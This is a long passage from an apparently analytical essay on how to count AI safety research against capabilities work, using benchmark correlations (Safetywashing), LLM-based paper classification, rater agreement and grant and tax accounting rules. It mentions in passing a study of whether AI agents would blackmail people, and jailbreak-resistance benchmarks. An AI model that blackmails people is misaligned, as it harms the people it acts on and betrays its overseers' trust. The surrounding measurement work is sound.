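But Ngo's own examples show that the test is a poor guide to effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on agent foundations, kept that research secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. Ngo could answer that he has given up sorting individual projects by their effects, but effects still matter to his argument because he offers the two dimensions as a guide to which research helps prevent misalignment.

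Ngo's definition is also narrower than safety. It places the ledger's misuse safeguards far from the alignment corner because they are engineering, although hardly anyone would call a filter for dangerous requests capabilities research. The scheme also gives each project a position on a grid, which Ngo admits is subjective, but calculating a safety share requires a number or a cut-off. The scheme seems better suited to its intended purpose of helping researchers choose what to work on.

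### One test, several uses

Evaluations are even harder to sort by purpose, because different people can use the same score for different purposes. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a search engine. Its creators intended it for experiments in scalable oversight, the problem of getting reliable information from AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as a measure of capability to compare with safety tests.

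The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A high score means a developer needs stronger safeguards, but a team working on scientific ability could see a high score on the biology questions as progress. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 cannot help design a weapon.

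Companies also use safety scores to present their products. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that recent commercial releases often use accuracy on a test called BBQ as their only measure of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across the models in the study, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. A developer that improves its model's reasoning can therefore report a fall in bias.

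Classifying research by its observed effect is harder for evaluations, because a test improves nothing by itself. The accountant would have to classify what the developer did with the result. If a test for dangerous knowledge finds none, the developer may do nothing, even though the test was worth running.

### Measuring safety against capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to replace arguments about purpose with measurement. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The paper examines whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models.

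They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. This gave them a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of weights on the 12 benchmarks that best separates the models. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

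capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the table and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. They then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the rankings match, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

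| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
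| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and it was difficult to guess which ones from descriptions of the tests. ANLI and the jailbreak prompts both come from people trying to make models fail, so both fit Ngo's worst-case criterion, yet they differed greatly in how closely they were tied to capability. Ren and colleagues list the distinction between corner cases and average cases among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable.

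The choice of metric can decide the result even when the subject is the same. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, which is what the "I don't know" project needs. One common measure, the Brier score, combines two things. In simplified form, with c for the model's confidence and p for how often it is right at that confidence:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

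The first term of the Brier score is calibration error, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, which is worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone. The team running the "I don't know" project could therefore move it between safety and capabilities by changing the metric it reports.

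### Later studies

Two studies from 2026 support the general finding but make it harder to turn into a counting rule. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were clear exceptions. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

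Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank models alike, and that shared format predicted this better than shared subject did. Some of the apparent link between safety and capability may therefore come from shared test formats. They add that weak agreement among safety tests need not mean the tests are bad, because safety may depend on the task, the user and the setting.

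Wang and colleagues examined tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Models' scores on the official metric correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. On a metric that counts only how many harmless records a model labels safe, the correlation was 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, and it fell as the number rose to twenty. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official metric.

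Eight of the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues used belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. Models from one family share much of their training, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

### From a correlation to a classification

One advantage of measurement over stated purpose is that an outsider can rerun a benchmark without knowing who did the research or why. Ren and colleagues describe how research can acquire a safety label because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, because a company wants good publicity, or because a grant-maker pays for safety. Under a rule based on stated purpose, all of this research would count as safety if its documentation stated a safety purpose.

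Their correlations describe differences between models, but an accountant has to classify projects. A team could raise a model's TruthfulQA score and change nothing else. The 81.2% correlation means that capable models usually do well on this test, which doesn't show that this team made its model more capable. Ren and colleagues consider hallucination tests open to safetywashing because they found that scores on them generally improve with capability. Yet in the Goodfire project, Prasad and colleagues cut hallucinations substantially while scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

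For a single project, comparing the same model with and without the work gives better evidence. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be informative in such a comparison, but they worry that researchers won't keep controlling for general ability. Early researchers on image recognition under poor conditions used metrics that did so, but later ones went back to metrics that improve automatically with a stronger model. A regulator could require the comparison for a company's accounts, which would mean extra training runs, but splitting the costs would still require judgement.

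Another objection is that a safety gain is still a gain when capability improves with it. A patient who gets a correct answer from a chatbot is safer, whether the developer trained the chatbot for honesty or just made it larger.

Ren and colleagues argue that such gains need no separate safety credit. If truthfulness improves as models become more capable, it will improve without safety research, so safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve. They also deny that more capable models are safer overall, because models with more factual knowledge also have more knowledge about weapons. The incremental method for RLHF is based on the same reasoning.

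This argument is persuasive as advice about where to send the next researcher, but weaker as a way to account for money already spent. An improvement that would have come anyway in two years still protects people in the meantime if it is made now. Part of the correlation may also exist because the developers of the most capable models did the most safety training. In that case, greater capability alone would not bring the same gains if the training stopped. Safety training is probably only part of the explanation, since TruthfulQA also had a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models, which have had no chat training.

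If researchers invented a good defence against jailbreaks and every leading developer adopted it, the strongest models would also be the most resistant, and resistance to jailbreaks would begin to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues foresee this and treat it as a sign that researchers can move on to other problems. But a counting rule based on the correlation would classify further work on the same defence as capabilities research because the earlier work had succeeded.

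With the other dual-use lines in the ledger at their logged time, the company's safety share depends heavily on the choice of test. If the company judges its 20 units of RLHF by MT-Bench, which has a correlation of 78.7%, all 20 count as capabilities and the share is 15.3%. If it judges the same training by resistance to jailbreaks, all 20 count as safety and the share is 35.3%. A regulator using this rule would have to fix the benchmarks, metrics and comparison models before the company reported its results.

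## Sorting published papers: probabilities, cut-offs and middle scores

Outsiders who want to apply these rules to a real company don't have a list of its projects or their costs, but they can read its publications. Several groups have tried to estimate how much AI research is safety work by sorting papers and blog posts, mostly with language models. Their estimates depend heavily on how they treat items that seem to be only partly about safety.

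### From titles to a trend

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, read only the titles. It gave each item three probabilities that add up to 1: one for safety, one for capabilities, and one for anything else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no.

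The author estimated trends from these labels by fitting a separate curve for each company. Each curve, made of segments joined end to end, estimates the chance that an item published at a given time is about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author called the fall at Anthropic "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. But the confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, even at the fairly lenient level of 0.1. This overlap weakens any ranking of the companies more than it weakens the trend within one of them.

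A reader then pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the author's program had not visited, and listed 15 examples. That is a lot compared with the sample of 86, and if the missing posts are mostly recent, they could explain part of the fall. The author agreed to include them in a second version.

### Ten papers at 0.4

Suppose a company publishes ten papers and the model gives each a 0.4 probability of being safety work. Adding the probabilities gives 4 safety papers, while rounding each to 0 or 1 gives none. Rounding picks the more likely label for each paper but gives a poor estimate of the total. If the ratings are well calibrated and the papers are independent, the chance that none of the ten is a safety paper is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

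For ten papers rated 0.6, the error is in the opposite direction, because rounding gives 10 and adding gives 6. Rounding can also distort a trend. A company whose papers drifted from 0.45 to 0.55 would seem to switch from no safety research to only safety research, while one whose papers rose from 0.05 to 0.45 would show no change. Rounding causes little error when nearly all the ratings are close to 0 or 1, which is plausible for titles about jailbreaks or image generation but less so for titles about RLHF.

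Rounding also causes a problem when there are three classes. A title rated 0.45 for safety, 0.30 for capabilities and 0.25 for other is more likely to be about safety than about either alternative, but its safety score rounds down to "not safety".

Adding the probabilities is therefore a better way to count papers, but it is not fractional attribution. A rating of 0.4 expresses the model's uncertainty about which label fits. Suppose two papers both get 0.5. One, vaguely titled "Notes on a training anomaly", could be about a deceptive model or a software bug, and reading it would soon move the probability close to 0 or 1. The other describes an RLHF run that served both aims, so reading it more carefully wouldn't settle which label fits. The model might also give an RLHF paper 0.95 because people usually file RLHF under alignment, even if the team had logged only 40% of its time as safety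 work.

The 4 in the example means that about four of the ten papers are safety papers, and a closer reading could change it to three or six. Fractional attribution would instead count 40% of the cost of every paper as safety, and for the reasons Thomas gave, reading the papers more closely could not correct that.

Applying a cut-off to real fractions works much like the primary-purpose rule. In the example ledger, rounding the logged time counts all 20 units of RLHF as capabilities and all of the evaluations and interpretability as safety. This lowers the safety share from 23.3% to 20%.

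### What companies do not publish

One commenter on the January study objected that its data could not answer its question. The commenter thought the relevant measure was safety's share of the work on leading language models, and companies publish little of their capabilities work on those models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science research, which makes its safety share look smaller. The author replied that successful results would surely appear after six months or so, but admitted never having worked at such a company. The commenter answered that leading developers rarely share research that helps improve their best models, although many still publish commercially useful safety work.

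The objection seems right, and a delay of six months would be much less of a problem than selective publication. A hypothetical company with 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects of equal size might publish 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes 16 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers, so 67% of its publications are on safety. If it publishes 20% of its capabilities projects the next year, the figure falls to 50%, even though safety is still 20% of its research. The January study discusses a similar explanation for Anthropic, where the people working on products such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal.

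Counts of published papers may be especially likely to miss dual-use work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers from the same three companies by hand. They warn that a company may hold back research that makes its systems both safer and more capable, because publishing it would help competitors. If that is common, publication counts leave out the projects whose classification depends on the counting rule. Delaney and colleagues also had to assign each paper to whichever of eleven research approaches fit it best. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about better use of human feedback.

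Counting papers also ignores how much work went into each one. The January author suggests weighting papers by number of authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, giving each institution a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors, so a company employing two of four authors gets half a paper. For five large AI companies, safety and reliability papers make up 17.8% of generative AI papers by raw count (383 of 2,157) and 20.0% by fractional count (255 of 1,272).

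These fractions divide a paper between employers, not between aims. Strauss and colleagues allowed each paper one subject label, and they defined alignment to include making a model functional and helpful as well as harmless. A paper about RLHF would therefore probably count entirely as safety and reliability research, even if it was mainly used in a product.

### Scores between yes and no

An online tracker that appeared in 2026 used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, by title and abstract, into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under safety. That share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year.

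The tracker also scores each paper it classes as safety on a seven-point scale for how centrally the paper addresses safety. The scores help separate papers about safety from those that mention it in passing, but a dual-use paper classed as general capabilities never gets one. The headline figure doesn't use the scores, and 48% of the papers it includes are about interpretability or alignment training, where dual-use work is common.

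A study from September 2026 made more use of its middle scores. Its author used three annual reviews of the field to gather 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, and asked how far their main results depended on progress in capabilities. A language model read the texts and found enough evidence to score 477 of them.

| Score | What the main result needed | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
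| 1 | No experiments on AI models, as with a mathematical proof | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models well behind the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time | 13 | 2.7% |

A study of whether AI agents would blackmail people got a 3 because, although it tested leading models, weaker ones blackmailed people too. A method that trained OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before answering got a 4.

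The middle score matters because a yes-or-no label would have forced the author to choose between asking whether safety research *needs* frontier models and asking whether stronger models *help*. Frontier models are needed for 2.7% of the items, while stronger models help with the 35.6% that scored 3 or 4. Someone who had labels only for need could not work out the second figure, which rises to 55% among the most cited quarter of papers.

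The trend also depends on the cut-off. The share of items scoring 4 (frontier-dependent) fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, while the share scoring 3 or 4 stayed between 35% and 39%. The fall is also based on very few items. The 2025 figure represents five items out of 268, and because only 13 items in the whole dataset scored 4, the 2023 figure can represent at most eight.

The share of papers that get a middle score depends on how the scoring instructions are worded. When the author rescored a sample of 100 with different instructions, 30% scored 3 under the stricter wording and 40% under the looser one.

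The scale also records how capabilities helped safety research, rather than a paper's safety share. The spillover from induction heads to H3 ran in the opposite direction, from safety research to capabilities. A paper can score 3 without making any model more capable. An accountant also cannot turn the scores into fractions, because they rank papers without fixing the distance between levels. A middle score can still keep doubtful cases visible, as a mixed category does.

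Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a scale that is closer to the accounting question. The paper is mainly about the neglect of anti-Black racism in safety research, which it studies by sorting 69,290 papers from ten conferences. A first pass picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. In a second pass, a language model classified safety as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal in each. Silva dropped the papers where safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

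"Co-equal goal" would make a reasonable mixed category, although the other goal need not be capability. But the headline figure, 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, combines it with "primary goal", so readers can't tell from that figure how many papers fall in each class. The online tracker's figure for the same year is 6.1%, which is only weak confirmation because both projects used DeepSeek models and very similar classes.

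### How far raters agree

If two careful readers often disagree about a paper, a company can choose the reading that suits it. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

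Silva had a second language model, from a different company, relabel a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was at least a co-equal goal, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed this test and chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Another statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, gave 0.79. The labels were fairly reliable on whether a paper belonged to the field and less reliable on how central safety or ethics was to it, which is the harder question for dual-use work.

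One of the paper's authors then reviewed the disagreements, siding with the main model in 29 of 34 cases on the co-equal test and with the second model in 18 of 30 on the earlier keep-or-drop decision. This review doesn't measure how often both models were wrong about the same paper.

In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one person and two language models label 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Each paper could have several of six labels. All three raters agreed completely on 60% of the papers. They agreed least on the label "Machine ethics and safety".

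The nearest comparison for two people sorting papers is *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), in which two cognitive scientists sorted 50 papers by the kind of capability each paper covered.

| Source | Raters | Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Two models | Keep as safety or ethics research | 0.89 |
| Silva | Two models | Concern is at least a co-equal goal | 0.46 |
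| Gupta and colleagues | A person and each of two models | Paper is about privacy | 0.88 and 0.88 |
| Gupta and colleagues | A person and each of two models | Paper is about machine ethics and safety | 0.53 and 0.51 |
| *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* | Two people | Which capability the paper studies | 0.70 |

None of these figures measures agreement on the split between safety and capabilities. The September study, which uses its own scale, comes a little closer. Its author scored ten papers by hand and gave the same score as the model on five. On the other five, the scores differed by one level, always between 2 and 3, and the model's score was higher in four. Ten papers are too few for a reliable agreement rate, but the disagreements were all about how much help from stronger models should count, so a clearer rule might remove some of them.

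High agreement shows only that raters understood a definition in the same way. Silva compared the labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers they called safety, only 27.3% were safety under Silva's definition. Another 31.0% went to a separate class for reliability and explanation, and 32.1% to general machine learning.

The "I don't know" project could easily fall into that gap. Silva's reliability class includes work on uncertainty, partly to stop general gains in reliability from counting as safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* gives a much broader definition, which Georgetown University analysts refined by labelling articles over several rounds. This definition covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects, but would probably exclude work that only improves general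 accuracy. A paper on the project could count as safety if it stressed the harm done by invented facts, but might not if it stressed benchmark scores. ETO advises readers to treat its counts as estimates, because there is no objective definition of AI safety research.

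## Time shares, thresholds and fixed fractions in tax and grant rules

Unlike the people and models who sorted published papers, a university that charges a professor's salary to a research grant gains money from how it labels work, and so does a company that claims a research tax credit. Governments have had to write rules for dividing costs in both cases, and people have had decades to find the weak points in those rules.

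### Hours and percentages

The simplest way to split a salary is by time. The Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for measuring research and development (R&D), uses time to count researchers. Statisticians divide the hours someone actually spent on R&D in a period, usually a year, by the hours people conventionally work in that period to get a full-time equivalent (FTE). A lecturer who spends 30% of a normal working year on research counts as 0.3 FTE, and a full-time researcher who joins halfway through the year counts as 0.5.

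US universities use a different denominator when they report staff time to the government. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, for example, defines "effort" as a share of all the work someone does for the institution, however long the week. If a researcher at an AI company with a normal week of 40 hours works 60, half of them on safety, her safety work is 50% of her effort but 0.75 FTE. Her other 30 hours would also come to 0.75, making 1.5 in total, which is why the Frascati Manual caps each person's total at 1.

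Federal grants pay for the part of a salary that covers work on the funded project. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compensation—personal services*, a university must base these charges on records that accurately reflect the work performed. The records have to cover everything the university pays the person to do, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%. The university can use an estimate made before the work starts only provisionally, and must review it afterwards and correct the charge.

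The same regulation makes an allowance for work that serves two aims at once. It describes teaching, research, service and administration at universities as "often inextricably intermingled", so it doesn't require a precise assessment of each. For example, a professor who shows a doctoral student how to run an experiment is teaching and doing research in the same hour. The cost of that hour is a joint cost, like the cost of an RLHF run.

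### Two settlements

The best-known abuses involved work that was easy to separate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Yale University to Pay $7.6 Million* (2008), some Yale researchers charged 100% of their summer effort to federal grants while doing significant unrelated work. Their academic-year salaries didn't cover the summer, so without the charges they would have earned nothing for those months. The government also alleged that some researchers moved unrelated costs onto expiring grants to avoid returning unspent money. The settlement covered more than 6,000 grants, and the $7.6 million was split equally between damages and a penalty. Yale didn't admit liability.

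The Scripps Research Institute, a biomedical research centre, paid $10 million in 2020 over similar allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Scripps Research Institute To Pay $10 Million* describes faculty who charged existing grants for time they spent teaching, sitting on committees and applying for new grants. The case began with a lawsuit by Thomas Burris, a former Scripps researcher. According to JD Supra, he claimed that investigators had to cover their whole salaries from federal grants, which made it "virtually impossible" to fill in an honest report. He also said that the form had categories such as "Research & Training" and "Administration", and that Scripps never told staff which one to use for writing new applications.

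Burris estimated that Scripps had overcharged grants by 20% to 50% for this work. Scripps called the matter an accounting discrepancy that averaged less than half of one percent of its annual federal funding. The two figures may measure different things, since salaries are only part of what grants pay for. No court ruled on which was correct.

In both cases the alleged motive came from how the institution paid people, and an AI developer could create the same motive by requiring each team to log enough safety hours for the company to reach a minimum. The allegations were also provable in principle, because an investigator can show that someone who reported 100% on one grant spent June writing an application for another. At Saint Louis University, where Burris went next, a claim close to 100% was enough to start an inquiry. None of this would help an investigator determine whether an afternoon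 on the "I don't know" project was 40% safety or 70%.

### How accurate the records are

People also get their hours wrong when they have no reason to cheat. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, logged the keystrokes of 33 students on an introductory programming course. They used the gaps between keystrokes to estimate how long each student had worked on each assignment, then compared the estimates with the students' own reports. The median report was 1.45 times the keystroke estimate. Before the course, 79% of the students had said they could remember how long they worked.

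Keystrokes miss some work, such as reading the assignment before typing. But about half of the reports fell outside even the widest range estimated from the keystrokes, whose upper limit counted every pause of up to two hours as work. Earlier studies, which compared people's estimates of their working time with their own diaries, found overestimates of only 5% to 10%. Hart and colleagues think those studies may understate the error, because diaries are also self-reports.

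Overestimating all hours by the same percentage wouldn't affect a safety share. A researcher who spends 20 hours on safety and 20 on capabilities, and overstates both by 45%, still reports an even split. If she overstates only the safety hours, she reports 29 safety hours out of 49, or 59%. The students reported one total for each assignment, so we can't tell from the study which error is more likely.

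Since around 2000, British universities have asked academics to report how they divide their time between teaching, research and other work, and funders use the results. KPMG's *Review of time allocation methods* (2012) found that the rules let people report on work they had done more than six months earlier. It also summarised older research on time records. According to one review, up to half of the data from retrospective surveys was probably inaccurate in some way. In a study of a British oil company, staff whose managers checked their timesheets tended to enter the hours their managers would expect.

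The system took each academic only about two hours a year. But universities had trouble telling research from general scholarship, and didn't know how to classify research that supported teaching. KPMG concluded that no process could guarantee reliable data by itself, and recommended checking the records against other information. KPMG also ran the system's support unit, so its doubts are probably more informative than its praise.

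### When 80% counts as 100%

The US research credit reduces a company's tax bill by a fraction of what it spends on qualifying research. For wages, the starting point is again time. Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a regulation from 1989, the company multiplies an employee's annual wages by the share of working time that went into qualifying research, unless it can show that another method is more appropriate. If the share is at least 80%, however, all of the wages count. With x for the qualifying share:

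counted share = x, if x is below 80%

counted share = 100%, if x is 80% or more

If an engineer earns $150,000 and works 79% of her time on qualifying research, the company counts $118,500 of her pay. At 80%, it counts the full $150,000. The extra percentage point is about 20 hours in a 2,000-hour year. The company pays her $1,500 for those hours, but they add $31,500 to the research spending it can claim. The tax saving is smaller, because the credit is a fraction of that spending.

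Under the 80% rule, a company doesn't have to subtract the time a full-time researcher spends in staff meetings. The rule can also override other limits. Research outside the United States doesn't qualify, so a company normally has to split the wages of a scientist who works partly in a US laboratory and partly in Antarctica, but the Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception if the 80% rule applies.

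A second 80% test applies to projects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* requires at least 80% of the research activities on a product to be part of a process of experimentation, which roughly means evaluating alternatives when the outcome is uncertain. In one official example, a carmaker redesigns a hood to save fuel, and 85% of the work on the updated model counts as experimentation. The other 15% also qualifies if it meets some basic conditions. A project at 79% fails as a whole, but the company can look for a smaller part that passes, such as a new carburettor within a motorcycle engine.

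A company can apparently apply the two tests one after the other. If 80% of the work on a project is experimentation, the whole project can qualify, and an engineer who spends 80% of her year on that project then counts in full, even though as little as 64% of her work (80% of 80%) might have been experimentation. The regulation does not allow the reverse order, in which a company would first round up its wages and then use the rounded figure to qualify a project.

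A jump like this encourages bunching, where an unusual number of cases fall just above a threshold. A company with an engineer at 78% could give her more research to do or reclassify some of her meetings as research. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of bunching at the 80% line, perhaps because companies keep each employee's share in their own files.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues, 2021) examines a large tax cut for firms whose R&D exceeded a set percentage of their sales. Firms bunched at the threshold, and the paper estimates that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported R&D. The threshold affected a firm's whole tax rate, so it probably influenced firms more strongly than a rule about one engineer's wages would. A 20% minimum for a company's safety share would be closer to the Chinese case,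 since the outcome would depend on one figure for the whole company.

### A quarter of mixed software

The research credit has a separate rule for software with two uses. A company can generally claim for software that it develops to sell, or that lets customers and other outsiders use its systems. Software for its own finance, personnel and support services qualifies only if it passes a demanding innovation test. The company has to show that the software promised a substantial improvement, that the project carried significant economic risk, and that no suitable alternative was available to buy.

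Many systems serve both outsiders and the back office, such as a retailer's system that customers use to place orders and staff use to keep the accounts. The tax rules call this dual-function software and presume that it is for the back office. Under the version in force in August 2026, the company can still separate out any part that serves only outsiders and count it in full. It can also count 25% of the remainder if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the remainder's use.

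With E for total research spending on the software and T for spending on the outsiders-only part, the amount the company can count is

T + 0.25 × (E − T), if outsiders make up at least 10% of the remaining use

T, if they make up less

Suppose the retailer spends $1,000,000 on otherwise qualifying work for its system. It spends $400,000 of this on ordering pages that only customers use and $600,000 on a database that serves both customers and accountants. If the retailer expects customers to make up 15% of the database's use, it can count the $400,000 plus a quarter of the $600,000, or $550,000 in total. If it expects 9%, it can count only the $400,000, unless the database passes the innovation test.

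The government considered several alternatives before adopting this rule in 2016. One commenter wanted the counted share to equal the expected share of outside use. Another wanted a primary-purpose test, and a third wanted software to qualify in full once outside use exceeded 80%. The table applies each idea to the retailer's $600,000 database, where "primary purpose" means more than half of the use.

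| Outside use | 25% rule | Proportional | Primary purpose | 25% rule, but all above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $150,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| 25% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| 60% | $150,000 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| 90% | $150,000 | $540,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The Treasury and the IRS said in the Federal Register (2016) that they preferred a list of specific back-office functions to the word "primarily" because a list is more objective and gives more consistent results. Their answer to the proportional idea was weaker. They pointed out that the 25% was optional, and that a company without it would face the innovation test. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a database with 90% outside use should get the same credit as one with 10%.

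One advantage of the fixed fraction is that companies rarely gain by exaggerating. Under the proportional rule, each extra percentage point of claimed outside use adds $6,000 to the retailer's total, whatever its starting share. Under the 25% rule, a company already at 15% gains nothing by claiming 40%. Exaggerating helps only if it takes a company across the 10% threshold, where one point is worth $150,000, and auditors know to check there.

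The company also has some choice about how to estimate use. The regulation allows any objective method that is reasonable for the industry, such as measuring processing time, data transferred or the number of screens in the user interface. If customers made up 7% of the retailer's processing time but saw 20% of its screens, the result would depend on the method chosen.

Another weak point is the boundary of the outsiders-only part. The retailer can count another $75,000 for every $100,000 it moves across that boundary, from the database to the ordering pages. A commenter objected that software can't always be broken into parts with only one use, but the government kept the rule.

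Companies have to make these judgements when development begins. Some commenters asked to re-estimate outside use after release, because a system's purpose often changes during development. The government refused because Congress had intended the credit as an incentive to do research, and a company that discovers later that its software qualifies would receive what the Federal Register calls an "unanticipated reward". If the company later improves the software for a new purpose, it treats the improvement as a separate project. A similar rule for AI would classify interpretability research when a company pays for it and classify later uses separately. A drawback of the tax rule is that it relies heavily on a plan written by the company that stands to benefit, and commenters warned that early intentions would be hard to document.

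### Applying the rules to AI research

An AI company could use the software rule with few changes. It would presume that the "I don't know" project was capabilities research, separate out anything that served only safety, and count a quarter of the rest as safety. It might be able to separate out a study of how doctors act on invented facts, but the training run would stay in the shared part.

The 10% test is the first problem, because it requires a separate safety use that can be measured. A retailer can count screens and processing time, but in the "I don't know" project the same answers serve both aims. A regulator could drop the test and give every dual-use project its 25%. A company could then add a safety goal to an ordinary product run and count a quarter of the cost as safety spending, which seems worse than arguing about percentages.

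Time shares carry over reasonably well to salaries, at least for tasks that staff can tell apart, but they work badly for compute. If a team spends half its hours on safety but its capabilities experiments use 90% of its processor time, a company that splits the compute bill by staff hours will report 50% of the compute as safety when the real figure is 10%. The research credit is little help here, because its rules treat computers separately from wages. The 1989 text covers payments for computer time only if somebody else owns and operates the computer off the company's premises and the company isn't the computer's main user. Those conditions suited the shared computers of the time better than they suit a cluster that serves one AI developer.

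Compute leaves better records than people do. The software that assigns jobs to processors can log who started each job, when it ran and how many processors it used. These logs make total compute use hard to dispute, but they don't record what the researcher hoped to learn. A company could make staff tag each job as safety, capabilities or both before it runs, but such tags have the same weakness as the advance estimates in the grant rules, which a university has to check after the work is done.

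Sampling could make the checking manageable. The grant rules let state and local governments record what staff are doing at randomly chosen moments instead of keeping complete time records. An auditor could similarly draw 400 processor-hours at random from a year's logs and examine the jobs they belonged to. If the true safety share was 20%, the estimate would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of it. Getting within 1 point would take about 6,400 processor-hours. Whatever the sample size, the auditor would still have to assign each dual-use job to safety or capabilities, or divide it between them.

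AI agents now do part of the research, and timesheets are unsuited to measuring their work. An agent has no salary, and a company can run fifty copies of it at once, so an hour of its work has no fixed relation to an hour of a person's. Processor time or tokens would be a more sensible unit. Agents can also leave a fuller record than staff do, because the company can keep their instructions and a log of every step.

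Someone still has to vouch for the split. West Virginia University requires whoever certifies an effort report to have first-hand knowledge of all the employee's activities. A researcher who directs dozens of AI agents may not have that knowledge of any of them. The company could ask the agents to label their own work, but they would be applying the company's definitions, and the company would have the same reasons to prefer generous ones.

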